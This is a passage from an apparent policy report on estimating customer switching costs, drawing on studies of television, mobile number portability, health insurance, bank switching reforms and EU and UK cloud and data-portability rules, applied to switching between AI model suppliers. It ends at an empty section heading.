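The customer picks the supplier with the highest score. The customer's sensitivity to price is *a* and the penalty for changing supplier is *s*, so *s*/*a* is the switching cost in money. If *s* is above zero, the model has *state dependence*, meaning that a past choice affects the present one separately from any effect of the customer's lasting tastes.

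Suppose many offices use AI model A and renew their subscriptions once a year. Model B is equally good. When the two cost the same, 12% of the offices move to B. When B is $100 cheaper, 27% do. In a *logit* model, the most common kind, the logarithm of the odds of moving equals *a* times the discount, minus *s*. With no discount, the odds are 12 to 88, and their logarithm is about −2, so *s* is 2. With the $100 discount, the odds are 27 to 73, and their logarithm is about −1. The discount therefore adds 1, so *a* is 0.01 per dollar. The switching cost is 2/0.01 = $200, which is the discount at which half the offices would move.

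This calculation ignores any lasting preference for one supplier. The same percentages would appear if switching were free but every office preferred A by an amount worth $200 a year. The calculation would then give a switching cost of $200 when the true cost was zero. Economists call this the *identification problem*, in which different explanations fit the same data equally well.

Watching the offices for another year can help distinguish switching costs from preferences. If prices are equal again, 12% of the offices that moved to B will return to A if moving costs $200 and they have no preference, compared with 88% if moving is free and they prefer A. Real data are never this clear, because actual customers have both preferences and switching costs, and the mix varies between customers.

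Which explanation is right matters to a regulator because making it easier to move helps offices that face a switching cost, but not offices that prefer A. If the regulator withdraws A, both kinds of office lose, and those that prefer A may lose more. Over five years, offices that prefer A lose $200 a year, or $1,000 in total, while the others pay $200 once. Withdrawing a model can therefore cause a large loss even when the switching cost is low and a rival model is available.

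### Estimates from television, phones and health insurance

Shcherbakov (2016), in *Measuring consumer switching costs in the television industry*, used data on cable and satellite systems in local American markets from 1992 to 2006, when satellite companies began to challenge cable monopolies. He had no records of individual households. To separate switching costs from taste, he looked for factors that influenced last year's choices but should have no bearing on this year's. If switching were free, a temporary discount last year would not affect who subscribes to cable today, so any such effect means that past choices are keeping people from switching.

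The estimates ranged from $159 to $242 for cable and from $212 to $276 for satellite, in 1997 dollars. Typical values were slightly more than half of a year's subscription. Installation fees made up only about 20% of the cost for cable, and Shcherbakov attributes the other 80% to hassle. But the hassle estimate is whatever the model cannot otherwise explain, so it would also include any error in how the model represents tastes.

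After South Korea's government began to let mobile customers keep their numbers when they changed operator, it counted how many moved each month, which is a rarer kind of data. *Consumers' Dynamic Switching Decisions in the Cellular Service Industry* (Kim, 2006) combines these counts with the operators' prices and plans, in a model where customers consider future offers as well as current ones. It estimates switching costs, in units of utility, of 4.0 for SK (the market leader), 3.3 for KT and 2.8 for LG, although the LG figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When Kim changed the model so that each customer could move only once, the estimates fell to 1.2, 1.6 and 1.0. Few customers moved more than once anyway, yet this assumption reduced SK's estimate by 70% and put it below KT's.

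A better solution to the identification problem is to find people who had to choose afresh. Ben Handel's *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013) studied a large American employer that replaced its health plans and required every employee to pick a new one, so that year's choices reflected tastes without switching costs. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their plan, even when prices had changed enough to make it a poor choice. Comparing the two periods, Handel estimated an average switching cost of about $2,000. This is a very large sum for filling in a form, and it probably reflects inattention as well as effort.

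### Separating cost from taste

Pakes, Porter and colleagues argue in *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices* (2021, last revised July 2025) that the usual methods greatly overestimate switching costs. They studied a Massachusetts programme that offered subsidised insurance to people on low incomes. Standard choice models put the switching cost at $987 to $1,527 a year, although the average premium was only $575 to $740. Adding data on members' age, health and past hospital use, up to 252 variables in all, brought the estimate no lower than $987. Pakes and colleagues suspected that members had preferences that no such variables could capture, such as attachment to a doctor whom only some plans covered.

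Their solution is to compare people with themselves. Imagine a member who likes plan A better than plan B by some unknown amount, *L* dollars a year. One year she leaves A for B. The extra price of A that year must have been at least *L* plus the switching cost. The next year A becomes cheaper and she returns. Now *L* must be at least the new extra price of A plus the switching cost. Adding the two statements together makes *L* disappear:

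fall in A's price relative to B's ≥ 2 × switching cost.

Her switching cost can't be more than half the fall in price that brought her back, however much she likes A. The programme's largest plan, BMC, charged an average of $1,171 in 2012 and $554 in 2013. If a rival's price stayed the same, a member who left BMC in 2012 and came back in 2013 would have had a switching cost of at most about $309. Members who stay away can show that the cost is above zero. If A is now cheaper than it was when they were content with it, but fewer of them choose it than before, some cost of returning must be keeping them away.

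Individuals also change plans for temporary reasons, so Pakes and colleagues apply this reasoning to groups of at least 50 similar people and compare the shares who moved. Each comparison gives an upper or lower limit on the switching cost, known as a *moment inequality*. The programme suited this method because BMC's price jumped after the regulator changed the rules of competition, while its benefits and hospitals stayed much the same. A little under a third of the members who left BMC in 2012 and remained in the programme returned to BMC the following year.

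From 158,994 observations, Pakes and colleagues estimated a switching cost of between $102 and $186 a year, with a 99% confidence range of $78 to $450. Even $450 is less than half the lowest standard estimate. They count any persistence in choices that lasting tastes can't explain as a switching cost, so their upper limit is more likely to be too high than too low.

The exact figure is less certain than the gap. Adding the assumption of a logit model while keeping individual tastes raises the estimate to $591. Splitting the members by income gives $240–257 for the poorer group and $408–432 for the richer one, both above the range for everyone together. Using only people's first choices in the programme as the point of comparison gives a minimum of $600 and no maximum, which the paper attributes to weak data.

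The difference has large practical effects. Pakes and colleagues asked what would have happened if BMC had charged a steady price in 2012 and 2013 instead of raising it and then cutting it. The standard estimates implied that its 2013 market share would have been less than one percentage point lower, while a switching cost of $186 implied a fall of more than 30 points. But the low switching cost doesn't work in a model that leaves out individual tastes. When they tried it, the model predicted that BMC's actual price rise would cut its share from 36% to 5% or less in 2012, whereas only 17% of its continuing members left that year. Many members were plainly reluctant to leave, but the two methods give different estimates of how much of that reluctance was due to the cost of switching.

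### Applying the methods to AI

Many people use AI models without paying. If both firms in Shy's formula charge nothing, the formula gives a switching cost of zero, whatever the real cost. Choice models have a similar problem. They convert the penalty *s* into money by dividing it by price sensitivity, which can't be estimated from the choices of people who pay nothing for any option. Pakes and colleagues had this problem with the poorest members of the Massachusetts programme, who paid $0 for every plan. Researchers could instead measure switching costs in terms of something free users put up with, such as waiting time or a limit on daily messages. They could also study paying subscribers, but these are probably heavier users with more to lose by switching.

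Shy's formula also works poorly for paid AI services because it ignores the cost of producing them. That omission matters little for a phone network, which spends little on each extra call, but an AI supplier needs computing power for every request. Suppose the two firms, which both charge 20, spend 15 per customer. Undercutting is then much less attractive, and using profits instead of revenues in the derivation reduces S_A from 12 to 3 and S_B from 8 to 2. If the firms sell at cost, both figures are zero again. Outsiders rarely know what a supplier spends on each customer, so they could not make this correction with much confidence.

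Choice models usually assume that each customer has one supplier at a time. An office that uses model A for programming and model B for letters might shift all its programming to B without closing an account. A researcher who records only the office's main supplier will see either a complete switch or nothing. Data on each model's share of the work would be better, but the researcher would still underestimate the cost of switching for users who had not already set up B and trained their staff on it.

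A harder problem is that AI models change quickly. The argument about leaving and returning works only if the customer's liking for A stays the same between the two moves. Suppose programmers leave A in March because B has released a better model, and return in June because A has released an even better one. If prices haven't changed, the inequality implies their switching cost is zero or less, when it might actually be large. Pakes and colleagues handled a similar change by discarding the 2012 choices of people who left a plan that had just lost the state's largest hospital group. A researcher who discarded every comparison that spanned a major AI release might have very little data left.

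Rapid improvement can also make switching costs look too high. A user who expects A to catch up next month has a reason to stay even if moving would be easy. Shcherbakov warns that models which ignore such expectations can give biased results when products change fast. When Kim simulated a market in which the Korean operators' plans would never change again, more customers moved at the start and hardly any did by the end, because they no longer had a reason to wait for a better offer.

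The main difficulty with hospitals and ministries is likely to be a shortage of cases. Pakes and colleagues had almost 159,000 observations, and the top of their confidence range was still nearly six times the bottom. A country might have a few hundred hospitals, each reconsidering its AI supplier every few years. The few that switch are also likely to be unusual. In Kim's simulations, the customers who switched in the first six months had relatively low switching costs, so an early estimate based on them would have been too low for everyone else.

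Finally, the person who chooses an AI model at work is often not the person who uses it. Suppose that changing models would cost a hospital $50,000 in fees and take 3,000 hours of its doctors' time, worth $100 an hour. The full cost is $350,000. If the managers who sign the contract consider only their own budget, they will switch whenever a rival saves them more than $50,000, and a choice model will put the switching cost at $50,000. The estimate could also be too high, if managers stay with a poor supplier because they would be blamed for a failed move. Researchers can avoid counting months when the hospital had no real choice. Pakes and colleagues used only the choices that members made in the annual enrolment period, and the equivalent for a hospital is when its contract comes up for renewal.

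Some of these problems can be fixed. Randomly assigned discounts would let researchers measure price sensitivity without a theory of how suppliers set prices. A public body could recreate Handel's experiment by making its departments choose their AI supplier afresh. But even a perfect estimate of the cost of switching suppliers would not include the cost of abandoning AI.

### Moves to no AI at all

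The outside option in Kim's model is to give up the mobile phone and rely on a landline or internet calls, and Kim sets its value at zero. This is normal practice, since only differences in utility affect choices and the zero point is arbitrary. But Kim also assumes that customers who give up mobile phones altogether pay no switching cost. That may be reasonable for a phone contract, but if a hospital would have to rehire clerks to stop using an AI system, the assumption leaves out the cost that the regulator wants to measure.

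The number of moves between suppliers can't supply the missing information. The table gives a logit model's predictions for two groups of the offices that use model A if they can also stop using AI, and if A and B are equally good and cost the same.

| Loss from stopping, compared with staying | Stay with A | Move to B | Stop using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| $700 | 88% | 12% | 0.1% |

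In both rows, about 13 or 14 offices move to B for every 100 that stay, so a researcher who looks only at those two columns will find a switching cost of $200 in each group. Stopping costs the second group seven times as much as the first, but only the last column contains information about that cost.

Researchers therefore need records of people who stop using AI and of people who start again. Pay television is a useful precedent, because a household can drop both cable and satellite, watch free broadcasts for a year and then subscribe again. The reasoning of Pakes and colleagues extends to moves like these. Suppose an office gives up AI when the price rises to $900 a year and returns when it falls to $500. If its need for AI hasn't changed, the cost of going back to human work and the cost of setting up AI again can't together exceed the $400 price difference, however useful the office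 finds AI.

An office that keeps paying after the price rises to $900 presumably expects that stopping would cost it at least $900 that year, and the true figure could be many times higher. The offices that do leave are probably those that kept their clerks, and they leave one at a time, so their experience would be a poor guide to a withdrawal that affects every office at once.

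## What number portability and bank switching reforms achieved

Economists who study prices and choices have to infer how much of a customer's loyalty comes from the difficulty of leaving. A reform that removes one obstacle to leaving and changes little else can provide more direct evidence. When a regulator lets people keep their phone number if they switch operators, the networks, handsets and tariffs are the same as the day before. If more customers then leave, or prices fall, the trouble of changing numbers was probably holding people back.

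Switching rates can change for reasons other than the reform, so researchers also need a comparison group that the reform didn't cover. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 customers switched each month before a reform and 18 did afterwards, while among customers it didn't cover the number rose from 10 to 13. The general trend accounts for 3 of the 8 extra switches and the reform for the other 5. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the reform. A suitable comparison group can be hard to find because a national reform usually covers everyone. Researchers then have to use another product, another country or the few people whom the rules left out.

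### Keeping a phone number

American businesses pay for the calls customers make to their toll-free 800 numbers. Until May 1993, the three digits after the 800 identified the long-distance carrier, so a business that changed carriers also had to change its number and reprint its stationery and advertisements. This ended when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made local phone companies install equipment that could send any 800 call to any carrier.

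Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, examined 219 contracts from 1990 to 1994 under which AT&T sold large customers bundles of phone services. Some bundles included toll-free calls. Those without them served as the comparison, because the other services had never tied a customer's number to a carrier. Portability lowered the average price of calls in bundles with toll-free service by 4.4%, while bundles without it showed no significant change. Since toll-free calls made up less than a third of the average bundle, this implies that the price of toll-free service itself fell by about 14%. The price of toll-free service that AT&T and MCI sold separately fell by about the same amount.

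Prices started to fall before customers could take their toll-free numbers to another carrier. Bundles with toll-free service became 3.4% cheaper between the FCC's decision in August 1991 and the launch of portability, and another 4.4% cheaper after it. A study that measured prices only from the launch would have missed almost half of the effect. The price of the largest contract fell by 12% more than that of the smallest, which Viard takes as a sign that big users had been more firmly tied to their carrier.

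Two features make this case unusually favourable. The FCC did not allow carriers to charge new customers less than existing ones, so AT&T could not limit discounts to the customers it wanted to win. The FCC also let customers cancel existing bundles when portability began, so some of the fall in prices may reflect their release from contracts. Viard had no full record of how many businesses changed carrier, so the study measures the effect on prices, not on switching.

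For mobile phones, surveys suggest that the number was only a minor part of the cost of leaving. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2006), in *Estimating the extent of potential competition in the Korean mobile telecommunications market*, asked 466 subscribers to choose between hypothetical phone packages around the time South Korea introduced portability. The average subscriber's choices implied a switching cost of about 41,000 won ($34) a month, and keeping their number was worth about 15,000 won ($12). In the Portuguese survey by Amante and Vareda, customers wanted to save €13.58 a month before they would switch, or €10.25 if they could keep their number, which is about a quarter less. Many had one- or two-year contracts or handsets that their operator charged a fee to unlock. They also worried that another network would be worse, which they could not find out without joining it.

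These are answers to hypothetical questions, but customers did respond when the Korean reform began in January 2004. Within about a week, 82,917 people had moved their number, according to Techdirt's *Korean Local Number Portability Results* (2004). All of them left SK Telecom, the market leader, because the regulator let its customers switch first and made customers of the smaller operators wait. Phasing in a reform this way creates a temporary comparison group, but it also distorts the early figures, because customers could take their numbers away from SK Telecom but could not yet bring them to it.

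Keller, Miller and Wei (2010), in *A Steady State Approach to a Network Externality Market With Switching Costs*, instead compared countries, using data on 218 mobile operators in 52 countries from 2003 to 2009. Thirty of those countries introduced portability at various dates in that period. Operators' monthly revenue per customer, the researchers' measure of price, fell by about $3 in each of the two quarters before portability began. The researchers suggest that operators were using low prices to sign customers up to longer contracts before customers became free to leave. If so, operators were replacing one switching cost with another, and an evaluation limited to phone numbers would miss the new one.

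Keller and colleagues also report that large operators cut their prices less after portability. This makes sense in theory, because a price cut meant to keep a few wavering customers also goes to everyone who would have stayed. But the result appears clearly in only one of the six versions of their analysis, and they describe the study as preliminary.

Using data from several countries, Lyons (2010) estimated that number portability reduced mobile prices by 7%, but argued that it was effective only where the transfer took less than five days. During a slow transfer, a customer may have to pay two operators or miss calls to the old number. Fees also discourage switching. If a new plan saves €3 a month, a €15 transfer fee cancels the first five months of savings. Incumbents can also delay the reform itself. In the United States, their resistance helped postpone mobile portability three times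 between 1999 and 2003.

### Britain's seven-day bank switch

Changing banks used to mean giving new account details to an employer, a landlord and every company that collected a regular payment. Britain's free Current Account Switch Service, which began in September 2013, moves a customer's regular payments to the new account within seven working days and redirects any payments that still go to the old one.

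The Current Account Switch Service (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 it completed 99.3% of switches on time, 75% of the public had heard of it and 92% of users were satisfied. But few people use it. Customers made 1,054,521 switches in 2025, and Retail Banker International puts the switching rate at less than 2.1% of account holders.

It is harder to say whether the launch increased switching. Banks and regulators disagreed about which accounts to count and whether to include switches that customers arranged themselves, so there is no agreed pre-2013 rate for comparison. *Trying to increase stickiness isn't worth it* (2016), a commentary by the consultancy Celent, put the rate after the launch at between 1.8% and 3.0% a year, depending on the definition, and found no significant increase. The service was also open to almost everyone from the start, so there was no comparison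 group.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the banks and published its final report in 2016. According to PYMNTS's *UK watchdog criticised for allowing bank account con trick to go on*, the CMA provisionally found that banks could "sit back and take their existing customers for granted". Some of the larger banks charged more for worse service. Even so, most customers had stayed with their bank for more than a decade, and over a third for more than two decades. The CMA suggested, among other things, making banks prompt customers to review their account at certain moments. In 2017 the operator of the switch service gave the CMA formal undertakings. According to the *Pay.UK response to CMA CASS undertakings* (2026), these included commitments on how long to redirect payments and how to raise public awareness and confidence.

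Customers made 411,384 switches between July and September 2026, according to *Current Account Switch Service records highest quarter of switching since 2023* (2026) by Pay.UK, which runs the service. That was 42% more than in the previous quarter and about 55% more than a year earlier. Customers made about 1.37 million switches in the twelve months to September, so at most 2.7% of account holders switched, if the number of account holders has not changed much since 2025.

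The procedure was still free and still took seven working days, so easier paperwork is unlikely to explain the increase. Bonuses are a more likely cause. *Bank account switches ramp up as Britons flock to Nationwide* (GB News) linked an earlier rise to a £175 payment for new customers, and *Barclays launches £600 switching bonus* (Dhanjal, 2026) reported that Barclays offered some customers £600 in October 2026. The count also includes every switch by people who move repeatedly to collect bonuses.

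The banks and the regulator still disagree about whether the service needs supervision. Lloyds Banking Group told the CMA that the undertakings had achieved their purpose, because more than 50 firms take part and customers know and trust the service. The CMA's *Provisional decision* in August 2026 was to keep the undertakings. Lloyds's evidence shows that the service works for people who use it, but doesn't show how hard leaving would be for everyone else.

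### Israel's reform

Israel introduced a similar system in September 2021. A customer applies online to a new bank, which moves the balance, securities, cards and standing orders within seven business days. But the old bank could stop the transfer if the customer owed it an unsecured debt. This rule created the comparison group that Britain lacked. *The Impact of Bank Switching Costs* (Frenkel and Segev, 2026) compared accounts whose holders had a consumer loan from the same bank, about a third of the total, with accounts whose holders had none.

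The study used monthly account records for 4.5 million customers, from a year before the reform to a year after it. It counted a switch when a customer closed an account and opened one at another bank within three months before or after the closure. Among customers without a loan, the reform raised the monthly chance of switching by about 6.4 in 10,000. The annual rate rose from 0.6% to about 1.4%, and the chance of switching within three years rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

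Switching rose for six months and then stayed at the higher level until the end of the period. If people had switched because the government's and banks' advertising made them think about their bank, switching should have jumped and then fallen back. Borrowers might also differ from other customers in how they respond to a new online service. To check this, Frenkel and Segev looked at customers who had both kinds of account during the two years, and found a larger effect of about 14 in 10,000 a month. Among customers who never moved between the two groups, the effect was about 4 in 10,000. The reform clearly increased switching, but the size of the increase is less certain than the precise main estimate suggests.

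The effect was more than twice as large for younger customers as for older ones. Banks cancelled about 18,000 transfer requests in the first year. Of these, 47% failed for technical reasons, such as problems with identification, and 38% because of unpaid debts. Records of cancelled requests are more useful than satisfaction scores for measuring what still prevents people from leaving, because they cover people who tried to switch and couldn't.

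### Why most customers stay

Even after the reform, about 96% of Israeli customers could be expected to stay with their bank for three years. Perhaps the reform did not remove other obstacles to switching. Or perhaps most customers are content, or can get better terms from their own bank by threatening to leave.

Opinion surveys don't establish whether customers stay with their bank because they are content or because something deters them from switching. In the British figures that Celent quotes, 75% of people said switching would be easy. Celent concluded that inconvenience had never been the main obstacle, and that customers stay because they know their own bank's faults and don't expect another bank to be much better. These customers may be content, or they may be deterred because they can't judge another bank's service without joining it.

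A better test is whether loyal customers do about as well as those who switch, which they should if they have good reason to be content or are bargaining successfully. The CMA's findings suggest that many do not, and Frenkel and Segev cite research by Basten and Juelsrud (2023) finding that banks paid existing depositors lower interest and charged them more for loans of similar risk. Some customers may still prefer a familiar bank enough to accept worse terms, but the evidence counts against the idea that most stay because they have negotiated a better deal.

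Easier switching may still have helped some Israelis who stayed with their bank. Overdraft rates fell sharply around the time of the reform, and fell further for customers who could use the new system than for those with loans. In January 2022 one large bank began offering small interest-free overdrafts, and others followed. Low switching after a reform can therefore mean that it worked, if banks improved their terms to keep customers. Frenkel and Segev had no data on account fees or deposit rates, so they could not tell whether customers gained overall.

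The responses to the Israeli reform and the British bonuses suggest that both explanations are partly right. Switching in Israel more than doubled when the paperwork became easier, so the paperwork had been stopping some people. In Britain, switching rose when the paperwork stayed the same but the rewards probably increased, so some people had been staying because they had little to gain. Neither change led more than a few percent of customers to switch, and it is still unclear why the others stay. Randomly assigned bonuses would show how much money it takes to get them to switch. Studying customers whose bank had closed would help separate switching costs from preference, much as Handel did with employees who had to pick a new health plan.

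Switching rates also miss customers who move only part of their business. The CMA estimated in 2014 that accounts opened each year equalled about 7% of existing accounts, well above the switching rate. Some were first accounts, but others belonged to people who had added a second bank and kept the first. GB News notes that customers can also switch without using the official service, and the statistics leave them out.

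### When easier switching raises profits

Lower switching costs don't always help customers. Bouckaert, Degryse and Provoost (2008), in *Enhancing Market Power by Reducing Switching Costs*, show that the effect can depend on whether a reform cuts everyone's switching costs by the same amount or by the same percentage.

In their model, two firms compete for new customers in the first period. In the second, each firm can charge its own customers one price and its rival's customers another. Suppose that switching costs are spread evenly between 4 and 14, that serving a customer costs nothing, and that there is no interest. The model then gives these results per customer:

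| | No reform | Cost falls by 3 for everyone | Cost halves for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-period price | −6 | −4 | −3 |
| Second-period price for staying | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Second-period price for switching | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Average total paid to the firms | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The first-period price is negative because firms pay people to join. Without a reform, a firm earns 6.4 in the second period from each customer it already has, but only 0.4 from each of its rival's customers, since few of them switch, so it will pay up to 6 to win a customer at the start. Taking 3 off everyone's switching cost makes it easier to attract the rival's customers later, so losing them at the start matters less. Both firms reduce their joining payments, and customers lose more from this than they gain from the lower price for staying and the trouble saved when they switch. If the reform halves switching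 costs instead, firms earn less from attracting each other's customers, and customers pay less in total.

Bouckaert and colleagues give number portability as an example of the first kind of reform and a clear guide to switching as an example of the second. Their result does not contradict Viard's, because the FCC prevented carriers from charging old and new customers different prices. Where firms can charge different prices, as banks can, looking only at loyal customers' prices could mislead an evaluator, who would see a fall from 8 to 7 in the middle column and conclude that the reform had helped. The result also depends on having only two periods and on customers not knowing their own switching costs until they have bought, so it is better evidence that this outcome is possible than that it is common.

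### What is as standard as a phone number?

These reforms all moved simple things between suppliers. A phone number or an instruction to pay the rent works the same way at every operator or bank, so a new supplier could take it over and do the same job. The regulator could also define success exactly, because it is clear whether a payment has arrived.

The nearest AI equivalent of the payments that a bank switch service redirects is probably the requests that a hospital's software sends to a model. If suppliers accepted requests in the same format, the hospital could redirect them to another model. Its written instructions and past records would also be easy to move, since they are mostly text. But a redirected payment still pays the same bill, while a new model would write a different patient summary and might leave out a drug allergy that the old one included. A regulator that reported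 99% of AI transfers as complete within seven days would know that requests were reaching the new model, but not whether doctors could rely on its answers.

Hospitals could address part of this problem by keeping a set of old records with doctor-checked summaries and testing any new model on those records before switching. A shared set would give regulators something closer to a standard definition of a successful switch. It would not cover staff habits or tasks where experts disagree about the right answer.

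The small number of hospitals would be a problem here too. If 300 hospitals changed AI supplier as rarely as Israelis changed banks, a reform with the same effect would raise the number of moves from about two a year to about four, which could easily happen by chance. The regulator might learn more from prices, as with toll-free calls, if it could see what each hospital paid. Introducing the rule for some hospitals before others, as Korea did with its operators, would provide a comparison group. The regulator would have to start collecting data well before it announced the rule, because suppliers might respond by offering discounts for longer contracts.

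All of these reforms also relied on a ready substitute. Customers who left SK Telecom or Barclays could move to another phone company or bank. No regulator asked how people would manage without mobile phones or bank accounts, so the studies contain no evidence about how hard it would be to abandon them.

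## What data portability and cloud switching rules achieved

Since 2018 the EU has applied the idea behind number portability to personal data and then to cloud computing, where a customer may keep years of records and software on a supplier's machines. Britain has investigated why so few cloud customers leave. These cases are closer to AI than phones and banks are, because suppliers store things in different ways and customers who switch have to rebuild part of what they had. But we have less evidence that the rules increased switching than we do for phones and banks.

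### The right to take personal data

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to an organisation, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and give it to another organisation. Wong and Henderson (2019) explain in *How portable is portable?* that the right applies only if the organisation processes the data by automated means and relies on the person's consent or a contract with them. People can have their data sent directly to a new service only where this is technically feasible.

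This right would do little for a hospital that wants to stop using an AI model. It belongs to individuals, so the hospital can't use it to recover its own corrections. Patients of a public hospital usually can't use Article 20 either, because the hospital processes their records as part of its public duties rather than by consent, though they can request a copy under another article. European regulators read "provided" to include data a service records while someone uses it, but not what the service infers from that data. A music service would have to hand over the list of songs a person played, but not what it inferred about their taste.

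Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act goes further than the GDPR, but applies only to "gatekeepers", large platform companies designated by the European Commission, such as Google and Meta. Since March 2024, the first gatekeepers have had to give users free, continuous and real-time access to data that the users provided or generated through use. Users can also authorise another company to collect the data, so a rival app could keep a current copy. Under the GDPR, someone may wait a month for a file that is already out of date. Continuous access makes it easier to use two services at once as well as to leave one.

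The GDPR right to data portability may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, it would redefine "personal data". Article 20 covers only personal data, so a narrower definition would also narrow the portability right.

### Exporting and importing

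In *The right to data portability in practice*, Wong and Henderson (2019) tested the GDPR right by making 230 real requests to a wide range of organisations. The replies came in various file formats, some of which did not meet the law's requirements. A customer can read a scanned letter, for example, but a rival's software can use almost nothing in it.

The GDPR lets users export their data but does not oblige any service to import it. A later audit examined both exports and imports at 182 online services, including the 100 websites that Germans visited most. The more popular services exported more data than the others and offered more ways to import it. This was a surprise, because economic theory suggested that dominant firms would release as little data as they could. The theory had little evidence behind it, since no jurisdiction had passed a right to data portability before 2018 and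 economists had to predict its effects with game-theoretic models (Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags, 2024).

One explanation is that a dominant firm risks very little by offering a generous export when few rivals can use the file. Suppose ten similar services all export data but only two import it. Users could take their data along on at most 18 of the 90 possible moves between services, even though every service would comply with Article 20. A regulator that counted export buttons would report complete success, so it should instead count the moves on which users can take their data with them.

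Both audits measured how well organisations complied with the law, not whether people changed service more often. That makes them weaker evidence than the Israeli bank records, which showed customers leaving.

### The EU's rules for leaving a cloud provider

Chapter VI of the EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and protects businesses and public bodies as well as individuals. It covers "data processing services", which include rented computing power and software that customers use over the internet. Hannes Snellman's *Switching between data processing services* explains that Article 23 requires suppliers to remove obstacles that stop a customer from moving to a rival service of the same type or to its own computers, or from using several suppliers at once.

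A supplier can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The move should normally take no more than 30 days, though the supplier can extend this to seven months if a faster move is technically unfeasible. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the right to leave overrides any minimum period in the contract, even if the contract was signed before the rules applied. Suppliers must also maintain an online register of the data structures and formats in which customers can export their data (Loyens & Loeff).

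Since January 2024, cloud suppliers have been allowed to charge customers no more for switching than the switch costs the supplier. From 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all, according to Article 29 as reproduced in Prighter's *Switching between data processing services*. Suppliers may still charge penalties for ending a contract early if they disclosed them beforehand. A ministry one year into a three-year contract could therefore move its data for free and still owe a large penalty. Suppliers could also use longer contracts to keep customers, as mobile operators may have done, so an evaluation should track contract lengths and penalties as well as transfer fees.

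The Act also distinguishes between moving data and getting the same work done afterwards. A supplier of basic computing power must take reasonable steps to help a departing customer achieve "functional equivalence", meaning that the new service gives a materially comparable outcome from the same input. Suppliers of finished software only have to provide open interfaces and export the data in a common format. A hospital that changes AI models would find comparable outcomes the hardest part to achieve, but its old supplier would probably have only the weaker duty.

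The Digital Omnibus would reduce some of these duties. Pinsent Masons note that Chapter VI makes no exception for small suppliers, and the Commission wants to add one. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes targeted exemptions for custom-made services and for certain smaller suppliers under older contracts. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* says the custom-made exemption excludes rented infrastructure. A draft committee opinion from the European Parliament (2026) accepts that small suppliers need some relief but warns that broad exemptions could weaken portability rights. BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an automated tracker, showed Parliament and the Council of member states still negotiating in October 2026. The custom-made exemption matters most for AI, because a model tailored by its supplier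 to one hospital is probably harder to replace than a standard one.

The Act has changed what suppliers do. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, published export formats for more than 200 services, and Microsoft now charges no more than cost to move data between clouds. It is not known whether customers now leave more often. Suppliers began to cut fees long before September 2025, so an evaluation that started then would miss part of the effect. A late start would have caused the same problem in an evaluation of American toll-free numbers.

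According to the CMA's *Appendix N*, IBM planned to charge its EU customers only the cost of a transfer from January 2024 and nothing from January 2027, but did not extend the at-cost rate to British customers. This difference may allow a useful comparison of how many customers switched in each place, although IBM's share of the market is small and few of its customers may have switched in either.

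### Why so few British customers change cloud provider

The most detailed evidence on cloud switching comes from the CMA, a British regulator. Its *Summary of final decision* (2025) reports that less than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year, an even lower rate than for British bank accounts. AWS and Microsoft each have 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure, and for years both have earned returns well above their cost of capital. The CMA did not estimate how much lock-in costs customers, but noted as an illustration that prices 5% too high would cost them about £500 million a year.

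It blamed fees for moving data out (*egress fees*) and technical barriers. Providers' features and interfaces differ, so customers can't easily compare or substitute them, and staff who know one cloud may not know another.

The CMA could not measure the effect of egress fees from what customers paid, because low payments could mean either that the fees were low or that high fees had stopped customers from moving. Because of this identification problem, the CMA's *Appendix M* instead calculates what each British customer of AWS, Microsoft and Google would have had to pay to move everything once, by multiplying the data it stored by the list price. The average was less than 10% of one year's cloud spending, or less than 5% a year over a typical three-year contract. Small customers faced proportionally higher fees, and for a few the fee exceeded 10% of their spending in each of the three years.

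The true burden could be lower, because the calculation ignores the discounts some customers negotiate, or higher, because a customer that runs two clouds side by side during a move may transfer the same data more than once. The calculation also divides the fee by the customer's whole cloud bill, although the fee matters only for work that uses a lot of data.

Even so, egress fees can't be the main reason that 99% of customers stay with their provider each year. If a rival were 10% cheaper, the average customer would recover the egress fee within a year. DIGIT reports that, in the CMA's customer research, fees were not at the front of customers' minds, whereas switching took IT staff away from their main work and was slower and more complex than customers had expected. OVHcloud, a smaller rival with an interest in the outcome, told the CMA that technical barriers were "the most important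 obstacle", according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*.

### The cloud companies' reply

AWS (2025) answered that the low switching rate reflects customers' choices. It argued that businesses use the same accounting software or email provider for years because it works, and that constantly changing suppliers would be less secure and less reliable. AWS complained that the CMA had no benchmark for how much switching a healthy market should have. It also said it had abolished egress fees for departing customers in March 2024, and that more than 90% of customers who move data out pay nothing for it.

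AWS is right about the benchmark, because a low switching rate alone doesn't show whether customers are satisfied or locked in, as was also true for banks. The 90% figure is less persuasive because it describes the data that customers move in ordinary use. A hospital that transfers out a few files a month would pay nothing until it tried to move ten years of scans. AWS's scheme for leaving free of charge at first required customers to remove everything within 60 days, which would be hard for a large organisation.

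AWS also argued that many customers use several clouds. AWS and its economists had earlier objected that the CMA's figures made this look rare because they counted customers rather than spending. Both ways of counting can be correct. Suppose one customer spends £910,000 a year across two clouds, and nine others each spend £10,000 a year on a single cloud. Then 10% of customers use more than one cloud, but they account for 91% of spending. A regulator that wants to know how many small hospitals would be stranded if a provider failed needs to count customers. The CMA also found that large customers who use several clouds still spend most of their money with one, so the second cloud may not be able to take over the first one's work.

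### What Britain did about it

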